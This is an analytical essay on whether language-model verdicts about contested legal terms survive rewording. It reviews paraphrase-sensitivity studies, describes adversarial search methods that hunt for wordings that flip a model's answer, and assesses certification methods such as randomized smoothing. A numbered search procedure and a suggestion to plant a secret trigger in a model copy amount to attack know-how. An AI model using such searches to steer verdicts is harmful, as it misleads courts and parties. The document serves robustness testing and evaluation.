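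Of the five mildest changes, swapping "yes or no" to "no or yes" most clearly leaves the question unchanged. The published counts don't include the number of verdicts this swap flipped, but they limit it to between 4% and 22% across all the models, because the two orders disagree exactly when one gives the minority verdict and the other doesn't.

Removing formats also favors the wrong models. On the reduced set, the 1-billion-parameter Llama without instruction training had the most unanimous stories, with 109 compared with GPT-4's 92. In the plain format, this Llama model had answered "covered" to all 138 stories. Ranking the models by stability alone would make it look like the best reader of insurance policies in the study.

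### What the insurance test leaves open

Some of the nine formats are hard for people too. Purushothama and colleagues say this about "Do you disagree that John is not covered?", which they included to see how models handle a convoluted but equivalent question. The people who had earlier judged the same stories saw only one format of the question, so there is no data on how often careful readers would misread the others. A tester should collect that data before counting a model's errors on the hardest formats against it.

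Reading the verdict from the first token could also have created some of the flips. Purushothama and colleagues checked this by reading all 1,242 replies from the 70-billion-parameter Llama without instruction training. The first token matched the written answer in 97.3% of the replies and contradicted it in 10. Most of the others had no clear answer to compare. Misreading therefore explains almost none of this model's instability. They checked only this model, however, and acknowledge that the known problems with first tokens mainly concern models trained to follow instructions. GPT-4 is one of those models, so misreading could explain more of its instability.

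The stories also test more than one word at a time. In one, a sculptor fills a bath with paint, the bath cracks, and the paint runs through the floor. The policy covers a sudden "flow of water from an internal source", and the question is how ordinary speakers would understand "internal source". But whether the policy covers the damage depends at least as much on whether paint counts as water. If the model's answer flips when the format changes, its view of the claim depends on the format, but its reading of "internal source" may not. Someone certifying a single term would do better to ask whether the case falls under that term, and leave out the rest of the policy.

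The nine formats were designed rather than randomly sampled, so neither the 82% nor the 5 in 138 estimates how GPT-4 would respond to the wordings that lawyers or policyholders would use. But the figures are enough to refute a claim that GPT-4's verdicts on such stories don't depend on how the question is asked.

### Reasoning models and a rival product

None of the 15 models wrote out reasoning before answering, and the cue at the end of the prompt discouraged it. Arbel and Hoffman criticize Choi's test for also making models answer without reasoning. Purushothama and colleagues accept that their results may understate what models can do. Two of them worked with Dawson Petersen on a follow-up, *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), which tested GPT-5 with and without reasoning on similar stories. With reasoning, GPT-5 was relatively robust to changes in the prompt, but its answers still didn't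 track human judgments well.

The follow-up result is the most relevant one for anyone certifying a model now, and it suggests that the near-total failure on the nine formats would not recur. A model that works through "Do you disagree that John is not covered?" step by step has a better chance of getting the logic right. But the follow-up used fewer formats than the original, GPT-5 is no longer a current model, and a "relatively robust" model may still flip some answers.

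Reasoning can also add variation, because the model may reason differently each time. Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme gave commercial reasoning models summaries of legal cases and asked which side should win. Purushothama and colleagues report that the same model could give different answers to the same prompt. Deciding a case involves much more than reading one word, so answers may vary more there than in tests of word meaning. Still, a tester who sees a reasoning model change its answer after a rewording should run both wordings several times before attributing the change to the wording.

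Kieffaber (2025) responds to Choi differently in *LLMs Are Bad Judges. So Use a Classifier Instead*. The paper accepts that language models give different legal answers to different phrasings, and promotes Arbitrus, a product that Kieffaber and colleagues built. They describe it as a classifier, which generally means a program that assigns each case one of a fixed set of labels. They report that it was perfectly consistent across all variants of the prompt in what they call a "mini-Choi test".

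They have a clear stake in the result, and perfect consistency on a test is weaker evidence than it sounds. Even if none of 100 independent variants flips the answer, the true flip rate could still be 3%. Being a classifier doesn't guarantee consistency either, since the BERT model whose topic labels changed under synonym swaps was also a classifier. Kieffaber goes further and argues that consistency, so long as people can amend it, is the highest aim of a judge, which would make Choi's test the defining one. But a system that gives the same answer to every question is also perfectly consistent, so a buyer would want to know how often Arbitrus answers no and whether it does so in the right cases.

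## Searching for a wording that flips the verdict

The researchers discussed in the last section chose their wordings without using the model's earlier answers. A litigant, or a tester checking what a litigant could find, can instead change the question slightly, see whether the model has moved towards the desired answer, and repeat the process from the wording that moved it furthest.

### The search step by step

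Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SECA*, automated a search for rewordings of exam questions that a model answers wrongly. Adapted to a yes-or-no verdict, it works like this:

1. Score the reference wording by the gap between its two answers, g(w) = log P(yes | w) − log P(no | w). The gap is positive when the verdict is yes and negative when it is no.
2. Propose several edits, by hand or with a rewriting model.
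3. Score the edits and discard any that fall outside the permitted set.
4. Keep the few wordings whose scores are furthest towards the opposite verdict.
5. Repeat from step 2 until a wording flips the verdict or the budget runs out.
6. Send the flips, mixed with other wordings, to raters who don't know the verdicts.

A search on the trampoline question might go as follows. The numbers are invented.

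| Round | Best wording so far | Probability of "yes" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Is installing an in-ground trampoline "landscaping"? | 95% | 2.9 |
| 1 | Does putting in an in-ground trampoline count as "landscaping"? | 90% | 2.2 |
| 2 | Would putting in an in-ground trampoline count as "landscaping"? | 72% | 0.9 |
| 3 | Would "landscaping" include putting in an in-ground trampoline? | 44% | −0.2 |

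A tester who recorded only the verdicts would see three yeses and have no reason to prefer one edit to another. A tester who also records the gap can tell after one round which edits are worth building on. If token probabilities aren't available, the tester can use the share of yeses over repeated runs instead.

In step 3, the tester should compare each edit with the reference wording, not the previous round's, because small changes can add up to a different question. Liang and colleagues do this, but one of their published sequences still changes meaning. It starts with "What is the wild progenitor of maize?" and later includes a candidate about the "most significant progenitor" among "ancient vegetation". A plant can be ancient without being wild, and "most significant" suggests that maize had several progenitors.

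Their program keeps three wordings per round, asks for three edits of each, and stops after at most 30 rounds, so it scores no more than 270 edits per question. A cheap model writes the edits. To save money, a stronger model checks only those that beat the best wording so far. The stronger model is given the correct answer to the exam question and confirms that the edited question has the same answer. Nobody can supply a correct answer for a contested word, so a search on "landscaping" would depend more on the human check at the end.

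### How much searching adds to asking again

Liang and colleagues tested the method on 347 multiple-choice questions for which every target model's most probable answer was correct. They put each original question to the model 30 times, did the same with the best rewording, and counted a failure if at least one reply combined a wrong choice with a false or unfaithful explanation. On US history, GPT-4o-Mini failed on none of the original questions but on 38% of the reworded ones. With only one try per rewording, the failure rate was 27%. On international law, where the questions mostly test recall, the failure rate over 30 tries rose from zero to only 7%.

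Chance variation can't explain the difference on history, because the original questions also had 30 tries. The experiment therefore shows that searching finds more failures than repeating the original questions does. But it didn't include an equal number of random paraphrases for comparison, so it doesn't show how much better searching is than sampling new wordings.

Some of the rewordings may also have changed the question's meaning. The checking model found no such changes in the final wordings, but the same model had approved the edits during the search. When two people reviewed a set of its decisions, one agreed with 77% of its approvals and the other with 68%. A search for wordings that flip the verdict tends to select edits the model approved by mistake, so the share of false paraphrases among the successes could be higher than these figures suggest.

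### Searching in both directions and counting the queries

In the trampoline dispute, the policyholder's lawyer would search for a wording that gets a "yes", and the insurer's lawyer for one that gets a "no". A tester with no stake should look for the permitted wordings with the highest and lowest probability of "yes", and report both probabilities. If they range from 40% to 99%, the model leans towards "yes", but the insurer can still get a "no". If they range from 2% to 98%, either side can get a confident answer in its favour.

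A search towards "no" may also succeed only because the model is biased towards that word. The tester can check this with clear cases, searching for a "no" on whether planting a hedge is landscaping and for a "yes" on whether parking a car is. If these flip as quickly as the trampoline question, the trampoline flip is weak evidence of how the model reads "landscaping".

The tester should report every query, including those used for discarded edits, abandoned starts and early attempts by hand. An ordinary user might stumble on a flip that takes ten queries to find, but one that takes 100,000 matters mainly if someone is determined to find it. The tester can also try random paraphrases with the same number of queries, a comparison missing from the *SECA* experiment.

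A search that finds no rewording that flips the verdict shows only that this search method failed within this budget. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) ran several search methods on the same models and questions. Each question came with a passage, and the methods reworded the question to try to get an answer unfaithful to the passage. The table gives the share of initially faithful answers that each method made unfaithful with a rewording that a judge model accepted as equivalent.

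| Model and questions | Synonym swaps | Rewriting model guided by a judge's scores | Adapted version of *SECA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, financial documents | 0% | 17% | 34% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, general topics | 0% | 25% | 31% |
| MiniMax-M2.1, financial documents | not run | 12% | 51% |
| GPT-5-chat, general topics | not run | 24% | 10% |

Synonym swaps alone found no failures in Llama-3.1-8B on the financial documents, but another search method found failures on a third of them. No method was always best. The adapted *SECA* did much better than the rewriting model on MiniMax-M2.1 but worse on GPT-5-chat.

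These rates don't directly measure how often a yes-or-no verdict would flip. In 56% of the failures that the adapted *SECA* caused in open models, the model refused, hedged or said it had too little information, and a verdict test would count most such replies as noncommittal. Sharma and colleagues also didn't test large reasoning models.

A tester can make a failed search more informative by using several searchers and checking that each can find a flip that is known to exist. For example, the tester could secretly instruct a copy of the model to answer "no" whenever the question contains "putting in", and see how many queries each searcher needs to find the flip. Letting the opposing party search also helps. Waldon and colleagues recommend open models partly because opposing parties can then question the same model under the same conditions.

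### Two edits to Judge Newsom's questions

Waldon and colleagues ran a small search by hand on the two phrases from Newsom's opinions. They used Ministral-8B, an open model from Mistral, at a temperature of 0.1 and with a fixed random seed so that others could reproduce the replies exactly. As a control, they first gave the model Newsom's own questions, and the replies largely matched those he had received. According to its reply, installing an in-ground trampoline "can be considered a form of landscaping", though it is more accurately "hardscaping" (work with non-living materials such as stone and concrete), a subset of landscaping.

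They then added one sentence, making the prompt "Is installing an in-ground trampoline 'landscaping'? If not, what would you call it?" The model now replied that the installation "is not typically considered" landscaping and offered labels such as "recreational structure installation". It still counted hardscaping as landscaping, but no longer classified the trampoline as hardscaping.

One could object that adding "If not, what would you call it?" changes what the user is asking. Waldon and colleagues reply that the extra sentence raises the possibility of a "no" without favouring that answer. They are right that the first question keeps its truth conditions, so the new wording belongs in a permitted set defined by truth conditions alone. The stricter standard of information equivalence is harder to meet, because people tend to add the sentence when they suspect that the answer is no, and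 a hearer could reasonably infer this. The sentence also asks for more information only if the answer is no, which may favour "no" in a model trained to give helpful, detailed replies.

To help settle this, the tester could add the opposite follow-up, "If so, what kind of landscaping is it?", and see whether the model moves towards "yes". If each follow-up pushes the model towards the answer it assumes, the model is following the hint. Asking people the original and altered questions would provide a further control.

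Their second edit is weaker evidence of a flip. Newsom had asked, "What is the ordinary meaning of 'physically restrained'?", and in the control reply the model defined it as being held back or prevented from moving "by physical force or means". Their altered version was, "In ordinary English, what kinds of meanings are associated with the phrase 'physically restrained'?" The model then listed six meanings, the last of which covered feelings of being held back "emotionally or psychologically". Waldon and colleagues conclude that the second reply contradicts the first, because it allows restraint without physical force.

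But the new question assumes that the phrase has several meanings, as they acknowledge, and it asks what is "associated" with the phrase, which is broader than its ordinary meaning. A sensible person would reply with a longer and looser list. Both replies are also only definitions, and a better test would ask after each one whether the cashier in *Deleon* was physically restrained. The difference could matter in court, since the Eleventh Circuit had already held in two earlier cases that the sentencing increase can apply without physical contact.

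Waldon and colleagues tested one small model on two phrases and generated each reply from a single random seed, so they don't claim that the replies are representative. They accept that larger models may be harder to manipulate, and present the exercise as a proof of concept. They report the edits that worked but not how many they tried, so their results don't show how hard such wordings are to find.

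### Prompt shopping

Critics have long accused judges of "dictionary shopping", or looking through dictionaries until one supports the reading they want. In *Snell*, Newsom thought chatbots carried less risk of this, at least if judges fully disclosed their research. Waldon and colleagues describe a similar danger, "prompt shopping", in which someone rewords the question until the model gives the desired answer. A judge may do this without meaning to, if they find the first reply unconvincing, sincerely think a second wording is clearer, and stop there because the new answer seems right.

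A wording found on the fortieth attempt looks the same as one found on the first, so disclosing the final question doesn't solve the problem. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes the same problem in research that uses models to label texts. It found that someone who deliberately chose the model and prompt could make almost anything look statistically significant, even when choosing only among the best-performing models. It recommends that researchers register all their models and prompts in advance and report the results from every one. A court could similarly require each side to file its wordings before running them.

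Waldon and colleagues add that automated tools could soon let judges, lawyers and scholars easily generate neutral-sounding prompts that lead to a chosen interpretation. A reader would find it hard to recognise such a prompt, because the way it was selected is suspicious, not its text.

### From eleven wordings to trained paraphrasers

An earlier study, *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024), measured how quickly the worst result falls as a tester adds wordings without searching for bad ones. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each everyday request in a set, and the researchers reviewed and corrected them by hand. A judge model estimated the chance, from 0 to 100, that a reply was better than one from GPT-4 Turbo. Llama-2-70B-chat, now an old model, averaged 29.18 with one wording per request. Taking the worse of two wordings lowered the average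 to 21.01, the worst of five to 13.95, and the worst of all eleven, including the original, to 9.38.

As the tester adds wordings, the lowest score can only fall or stay the same, and random variation in the replies or the judging would produce some of this fall even if wording had no effect. The scores also measure the quality of a reply rather than a verdict, though one of the examples does involve a verdict. When asked to judge from the subject line "Dermatologists don't like her!" whether an email was spam, Llama-2-7B-chat replied that it probably was. When asked to "examine the email topic" and decide whether it "should be categorized as spam", the model replied that it did not appear to be.

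Cao and colleagues also tried to predict which wording would do worst, and mostly failed. Three Llama models of different sizes had the same worst wording in only 2% of cases. The probability a model assigned to the text of a request didn't predict its performance either. When asked to choose between its own best and worst wordings, Llama-2-70B-chat picked the better one 59% of the time, and the other models tested were close to chance. A tester therefore can't expect to spot a damaging wording just by reading it.

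More recently, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, trained a small paraphrasing model by rewarding it when a paraphrase differed from the alternatives and made another small model, Qwen2.5-3B, answer a factual question wrongly. A paraphrase earned no reward if a judge model decided that its meaning had changed. They then used the trained paraphraser against other models, counting only questions that each model had originally answered correctly.

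| Target model and question set | Wrong after one paraphrase | Wrong after at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 55% | 87% |
| GPT-5, SimpleQuestions | 9.9% | 26% |
| GPT-5, PopQA | 8.3% | 18% |
| GPT-5, TruthfulQA | 6.2% | 15% |

The generator had never trained on answers from Llama or GPT-5, so someone could prepare wordings on one model and use them on another with few queries. This fits the finding that models rarely share their worst wording, because a type of phrasing can cause errors in many models without being the worst for each. GPT-5 was much more stable than the others, although it is no longer a current model. Its failures were concentrated on certain questions. If each paraphrase of a SimpleQuestions item had independently had a 9.9% chance of causing an error, at least one of five paraphrases would have caused an error on 41% of the questions instead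 of 26%.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the paraphraser caused errors on 34% of the TruthfulQA questions with one try before training and 55% after. But training also raised the share of paraphrases that the judge accepted as equivalent from 65% to 87%, and only accepted paraphrases could count as failures. Dividing the error rates by these shares gives a rough error rate per accepted paraphrase of 53% before training and 63% after. By that estimate, more than half of the improvement came from producing more acceptable paraphrases, and the rest from making the accepted ones more likely to cause errors.

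The same judge also decided which paraphrases were acceptable during training, so the generator may have learned to change the meaning in ways this judge misses. Yu and colleagues describe their method as a research tool that is not enough on its own to certify a model.

### Why a search finds what a sample misses

A simplified model of the score helps to explain the advantage of searching. Suppose that d numbers, x = (x₁, ..., x_d), describe each wording, and that the gap between "yes" and "no" is linear:

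g(x) = a₁x₁ + ... + a_d x_d + b.

An edit moves x by a step of length L. The most damaging step of that length points directly against a and lowers the gap by ‖a‖L, where ‖a‖ is the length of a. A step in a random direction changes the gap by ‖a‖L cos θ, where θ is the angle between the step and a. In d dimensions, the squared coordinates of a random unit vector add up to 1, so each averages 1/d, and the typical size of cos θ is 1/√d. Llama-3.1-8B represents each token internally with 4,096 values, so a random step typically moves the gap only 1/64 as far as the most damaging step.

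Suppose the gap starts at 3, which means a 95% probability of "yes", and the best permitted step would lower it by 6. A typical random step changes the gap by only about 0.09, so a tester who samples at random sees a probability of about 95% nearly every time. To flip the verdict, a random step would have to lower the gap by at least 3, half as much as the best step, and the chance of that is less than one in 10^200. The verdict would therefore look stable in the sample even though a permitted step could flip it.

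Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a version of this result. For a linear classifier in d dimensions, a step in a random direction usually has to be about √d times as long as the shortest step that changes the label. They also showed that the factor falls to about √(d/m) for a searcher who can pick the best step within m randomly chosen dimensions. When d is 4,096 and m is 1% of d, the factor is 10 instead of 64, so even this limited search has a large advantage over chance. The results extend to nonlinear classifiers if the boundary between the labels is nearly flat on the relevant scale.

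A similar argument works for text, where changes are separate choices of phrasing rather than steps in arbitrary directions. Suppose a long case description has 100 places where either of two phrasings is acceptable, and each choice moves the gap up or down by one unit. If someone chooses at random, most of the effects cancel out, and the total shift is typically about 10 units. The best combination shifts the gap by 100. If a flip requires a shift of 40 units, about one random wording in 25,000 will produce it. A searcher who starts from a wording whose effects sum to zero, changes one place at a time and keeps the changes that help will need about 40 queries.

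This advantage shrinks when the question is short. "Is installing an in-ground trampoline 'landscaping'?" may have only ten such places, which gives 1,024 combinations, so a tester could try them all. A litigant who also writes the description of the case can vary the wording in many more places.

Both versions leave out a lot. The effect of one edit usually depends on the others, so a search can get stuck at a wording that no single change improves, even though two changes together would flip the verdict. The most damaging combination may be ungrammatical or fall outside the permitted set. A searcher also doesn't know a, so they have to learn from queries which changes help. The picture also makes random sampling look worse than it is. Real paraphrases are larger steps than it assumes, and some change an answer's probability by orders of magnitude, which is why Choi's random paraphrases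 flipped some contract verdicts so often.

### The evidence on word meaning itself

No published study appears to have run an automated search for equivalent wordings that flip a model's reading of a contested term. Waldon and colleagues studied questions about such terms but edited the wording by hand. Other studies automated the search, but they looked for wrong answers to factual or exam questions and for answers that departed from a supplied passage.

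The nearest legal example is *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026), which used ProTeGi, an automatic prompt rewriter, to improve models' grades on legal questions. The optimised prompts consistently beat the benchmark's own prompt across areas of law, jurisdictions and languages. Prompts tuned to a strict grader tended to become restrictive and specific to particular cases, while those tuned to a lenient grader worked more widely. But the rewrites were chosen to raise grades and did not have to keep the original prompt's meaning, so the study does not show whether an equivalent wording can reverse a model's reading of a term.

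It's unclear whether a search would find flips more easily on word meaning than on exam questions. With a contested term, the model may start close to a tie between answers because it has no firmly learned fact to rely on. But a question about one word offers fewer places to edit, and a current model that reasons before answering may work out that two wordings are equivalent. The insurance stories that Purushothama and colleagues used would suit a first experiment, because people have already judged them and the search could start from the nine question formats.

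## What a guarantee over every wording would require

Even if a search finds no flip, a longer or different search might have found one. A tester who sees only the model's answers can rule that out only by querying every wording in the permitted set.

Suppose a tester puts 10,000 permitted wordings of the trampoline question to a model and gets a yes every time. A second model could give the same answers as the first on every wording except one permitted wording that the tester didn't try, where it answers no. Both models would produce the same 10,000 yeses, so those answers can't prove that a model is stable in the worst case.

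Choosing each query in light of earlier answers doesn't help, because the two models give identical answers until a query uses the one wording on which they differ. Choosing queries at random doesn't help much either, because a random sample of 1% of the permitted wordings will miss that wording 99% of the time.

A proof that excludes the second model as contrived has to show that ordinary training is unlikely to produce a flip on exactly one wording. That may be true, but it is an assumption about how the model works inside. People can also make such models on purpose, for example with the secret "putting in" instruction suggested earlier as a check on searchers.

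A tester can still get a worst-case guarantee by trying every permitted wording or by proving something from the model's internal structure. The remaining option is to replace the model's single answer with a procedure whose answers to different wordings constrain one another.

### Trying every permitted wording

A tester can define the set of permitted wordings with a small grammar, which is a template with a fixed list of options for each part. In the template, X stands for the case and Y for the term.

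| Part | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pattern | Is X Y? Is X a form of Y? Does X count as Y? Does X qualify as Y? Does Y include X? Does Y cover X? | 6 |
| Verb in X | installing, putting in, setting up | 3 |
| Object in X | an in-ground trampoline, a sunken trampoline, a trampoline set into the ground | 3 |
| Y | "landscaping" with or without quotation marks | 2 |
| Instruction | Answer yes or no. Answer no or yes. Reply yes or no. Reply no or yes. | 4 |

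The grammar produces 6 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 432 wordings, few enough for raters to read them all and for a tester to try them all in minutes. If the model always gives the same reply to the same text and answers yes to all 432, it is stable over this set, and that claim needs no confidence level.

If the replies vary at random, the tester has to run each wording repeatedly to find its likelier answer. Fourteen independent yeses in a row for each wording are enough. A wording for which "yes" is not the likelier answer would produce such a run with a probability of at most 0.5^14, so the chance that any of the 432 wordings passes wrongly is at most 432 × 0.5^14, or about 2.6%. The whole test takes 432 × 14 = 6,048 queries.

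The number of wordings grows quickly with the length of the text. A case description that can be phrased in three acceptable ways at each of 20 places has about 3.5 billion versions. The result also applies to only one term and one case, so a tester who wants to certify "landscaping" for retaining walls has to start again.

The grammar also leaves out most of what people would type, including casual phrasing, spelling mistakes and follow-up questions. For these wordings, the 432 yeses are only a sample, and not a random one. A developer can keep other wordings from reaching the model by making users choose from menus, but a court can't control what a litigant types into a chatbot at home.

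### Limiting how far an answer can move

Someone with access to the model's weights can try to prove that similar inputs get similar outputs. A function f has a Lipschitz bound K if

|f(x₁) − f(x₂)| ≤ K · ‖x₁ − x₂‖

for all inputs x₁ and x₂, where ‖x₁ − x₂‖ is the distance between them. Suppose f is the gap between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no", the gap is 3, and K is 10. An input would have to be at least 0.3 away to bring the gap to zero, so nothing closer can flip the verdict.

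It is hard to build a language model that performs well and has a small enough K. Language models are usually transformers, which combine information from different tokens in a step called self-attention. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) explain in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* that standard self-attention has no finite bound that holds for all inputs. To get one, they changed the design and constrained the weights throughout training. A model with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 predicted the next token correctly 21% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model of that size. When they relaxed the constraints enough to match the ordinary model, the bound rose to 10^264.

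A bound that large rules out nothing. The model may be much less sensitive than the bound allows, because combining the bounds of a network's components assumes the worst case at every step. The largest internal value Newhouse and colleagues saw in one batch of text was only 160, and they conclude the model operates far from the worst case. But a certificate needs a proven bound, and calculating the smallest valid one exactly is computationally hard.

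Other methods avoid the looseness by checking exactly whether any flip exists within a given distance. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reported that none of these had scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations (internal values), which are far smaller than language models.

Text raises a further difficulty because a simple paraphrase can change the model's input substantially. Replacing "installing" with "putting in" changes the numbers that represent the wording and shifts every later word by one place. A certified distance large enough to cover the new wording may well also cover words with quite different meanings.

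Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, give a recent example of what such a certificate contains. They model a change of prompt as random noise in the numbers that enter some part of the network, and limit how far one output can shift:

ε = C + cγ√(2n ln(2m/φ)).

Here C is an upper limit on the average shift that the noise causes, γ is the Lipschitz bound, and c is the most that noise can change any one input number. The certificate covers m examples with n input numbers each. With probability at least 1 − φ, the output shifts by no more than ε on all m examples.

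With n = 4,096, c = 0.01, γ = 1, m = 1 and φ = 0.05, the second term is about 1.74. A plain Lipschitz bound is tighter and uses the same information. Noise within those limits can move the input by at most c√n = 0.64, so the output can shift by at most 0.64, whether the noise is random or chosen by an opponent. If distance is Euclidean, the plain bound is smaller for any choice of values.

Their other formula is more useful because it doesn't need a Lipschitz bound:

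ε = C + √(Vm/φ),

where V is an upper limit on the variance of the shift. A tester can estimate C and V by trying many random changes. The result then holds only for changes drawn in the same random way, and at φ = 0.1 it allows one change in ten to shift the output further than ε. A litigant needs only one of those. Zhou and colleagues are open about this and describe the changes they study as non-adversarial.

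The researchers tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on classification tasks. One set of tests randomly changed the prompt's format, and the other added typing errors, markup and lookalike characters. One version of the certificate requires an example to be further from the decision boundary than the expected shift plus an allowance for random variation. At φ = 0.1, it covered an average of 8% to 9% of examples under format changes and 9% to 32% under text changes, depending on the model. These shares rose when the researchers corrected the average shift. None of the changes was a paraphrase, so the results don't show how many examples the certificate would cover if "is" were replaced with "counts as".

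### Replacing one answer with a vote

Randomised smoothing gives up on guaranteeing the model's own answer. It makes many randomly altered copies of the input, puts each to the model, and guarantees the majority verdict instead. Cohen and colleagues did this with photographs by adding random noise to every pixel. If there are two labels and a share p of the noisy copies gets the winning one, the vote stays the same for any alteration shorter than

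σΦ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, that distance is about 1.16. The proof assumes nothing about the model, so it works for a network of any size.

A guarantee for the vote is possible, even though no finite set of answers can prove the model stable, because noisy versions of two similar pictures are often the same pictures. A lopsided vote on one therefore limits how the vote on the other can go. The model itself gets no guarantee and may change its answer on a picture where the vote stays the same. The argument about finite sets of answers also applies to the vote beyond the certified distance. Cohen and colleagues proved that for any alteration beyond that distance, some model would have produced the same vote on the original picture and a different winner on the altered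 one.

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, hid most of the pixels at random instead of adding noise. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, applied the idea to words. Suppose a question has h words, each copy leaves k of them visible, and an opponent substitutes d words. A copy that hides all the substituted words is identical before and after the substitution, so its vote can't change. The share of copies that show at least one substituted word is

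Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k),

where C(h, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from h. In the worst case all of those copies switch sides, so the winner is safe if its share of the vote minus Δ is still above 50%.

The question "Would an ordinary speaker of American English say that installing an in-ground trampoline behind a suburban house counts as landscaping?" has 20 words. If each copy shows only four of them, there are 4,845 different copies, and each word appears in 969, or 20%. One substitution can therefore change up to 20% of the votes, so a majority must exceed 70% to be certain of surviving it. For example, if 3,500 copies get a yes and one substitution changes 969 of those to no, 2,531 yeses remain, which is still a majority. Two substitutions can affect about 37% of the copies, so the vote must exceed about 87%. Three can affect 51%, so even a unanimous vote isn't enough.

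Showing fewer words makes the guarantee stronger.

| Words visible out of 20 | Vote needed for one substitution | Vote needed for two | Most substitutions a unanimous vote can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 60% | 9 |
| 2 | 60% | 69% | 5 |
| 4 | 70% | 87% | 2 |
| 8 | 90% | impossible | 1 |
| 10 | impossible | impossible | 0 |

Zeng and colleagues estimate the vote from a random sample of copies because they consider it impractical to try them all. They count 1,860,480 ways to hide five words out of 20, but this treats each order of picking the same five words as a separate copy. Without these duplicates, there are only 15,504 copies. For a question this short, a tester can run the model on every copy and avoid sampling error.

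### What the model sees in each copy

The guarantee requires the model to answer each time from only a few words of the question. With four words visible, one copy might show only "ordinary", "that", "suburban" and "as". Only 3% of the copies contain both "trampoline" and "landscaping", and in the rest the model has to guess what the question was. With nine words visible, the most that allows any guarantee for a question of this length, the figure rises to 19%. Any majority large enough for the guarantee must therefore come mostly from copies that leave out the case, the term or both.

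How much this matters depends on the task. Zeng and colleagues trained classifiers on text with some of the words hidden. On news topics, accuracy was 96.2% with 40% of words hidden and 91.1% with 90% hidden, probably because many words in a sports report point to sport. On the sentiment of film reviews, accuracy fell from 92.4% with 20% or 30% of words hidden to 81.4% with 80% hidden. With 90% hidden, the training failed. Sentiment often depends on one or two words, as a question about the meaning of "landscaping" does. A commercial chatbot would also be at a disadvantage, since nobody has trained it to classify text with most of the words missing.

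Zeng and colleagues report that over half the news texts were safe against any five substitutions and over half the reviews against any two. These figures depend on subtracting only a fraction β of Δ, because not every copy that shows a substituted word had voted for the winner. That is valid if β is the right fraction for the words the opponent changes. But Zeng and colleagues set β equal to the winner's overall share of the vote, which is an average over words picked at random.

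An opponent would replace the most influential word. Suppose the model answers "yes" on 65% of the copies of the 20-word question with four words visible. Each word is visible in 20% of the copies. The shortcut subtracts 65% of 20%, or 13 points, and certifies "yes" at 52%. But if the model answered "yes" on every copy that shows "trampoline", replacing that word could lower that share by the full 20 points, to 45%. A certificate should use the plain rule of Levine and Feizi, which subtracts the full 20 points.

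*CluCERT* (2025) fills the hidden places with similar words, so the model reads a complete sentence in every copy. This seems much better suited to questions about meaning, but the vote is only as good as the replacements, and the method still targets changes to a few individual words. *RobustMask* (2025) still uses masking, applying it to systems that rank search results, for which trying every altered document would take too long.

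### One edit can reverse the question

The guarantee also covers substitutions that change the question's meaning. If the vote on the 20-word question is "yes" and is safe against any one substitution, it must also be "yes" when "plumbing" replaces "landscaping", which would be a mistake for a reader of the question. The vote can be this stable only because it depends so little on any single word, including the one whose meaning is in dispute.

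A tester could keep "trampoline" and "landscaping" visible in every copy and hide only some of the other 18 words. With four of those visible, the same proof requires a vote of about 72% and covers one substitution among the 18. That is an improvement, but "say" is one of the 18, and replacing it with "deny" reverses the question.

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) point out in *CERT-ED* that a guarantee covering only substitutions no longer holds if a single word is inserted. Their method deletes words at random instead of masking them, and its guarantee covers insertions and deletions as well as substitutions. If each word has an 80% chance of deletion and there are two possible answers, a 70% vote is enough to guarantee the answer against one edit of any kind. Two edits require 86%, and three require about 99%. When they deleted 90% of the words in film reviews averaging 231 words,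 accuracy fell from 93.5% to 88.3%, and the median guarantee covered two edits.

Covering insertions makes the problem with meaning worse. Inserting "not" turns "Is installing an in-ground trampoline landscaping?" into "Is installing an in-ground trampoline not landscaping?", which changes the right answer. But "Would landscaping include putting in an in-ground trampoline?" means much the same as the six-word original and is six edits away from it. A guarantee that covered this paraphrase would also have to cover every other text within six edits, including any question of up to six words on any subject. The *CERT-ED* paper acknowledges that a few edits can change the meaning in some tasks, and treats paraphrasing whole sentences as a separate kind of attack.

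Researchers often compare these guarantees by the number of texts they cover, which can be misleading. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) adjusted the rate of deletion to the length of the text and increased the median number by up to 30 orders of magnitude. That is progress against someone who tampers with a few words of a spam message. But with a vocabulary of about 50,000 words, a 20-word question has about a million one-word substitutions. Nearly all the resulting texts are nonsense or ask something else, and none is a full rewrite.

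Restricting substitutions to a published list of synonyms would exclude "plumbing" and "deny". SAFER, an earlier voting method, does this, but Zeng and colleagues object that real attackers won't keep to the defender's list. The objection matters less for a certificate, because whoever writes one has to state which substitutions it covers anyway. A synonym list allows only word-for-word swaps, so it doesn't cover changes in sentence structure, and someone has to check that each synonym fits the context.

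### Voting over a published set of wordings

A simpler procedure ignores the user's phrasing of the question. The operator publishes a panel of, say, 25 wordings with blanks for the case and the term. The user fills in the blanks, the model answers all 25 questions, and the majority verdict is the result. If the model's replies don't vary at random, each pair of case and term gets one verdict, which nobody can change by rewording the question. Zhou and colleagues mention a related method, template ensembling, and object that it takes several runs per prompt. But for a yes-or-no question in a lawsuit, 25 short queries cost almost nothing.

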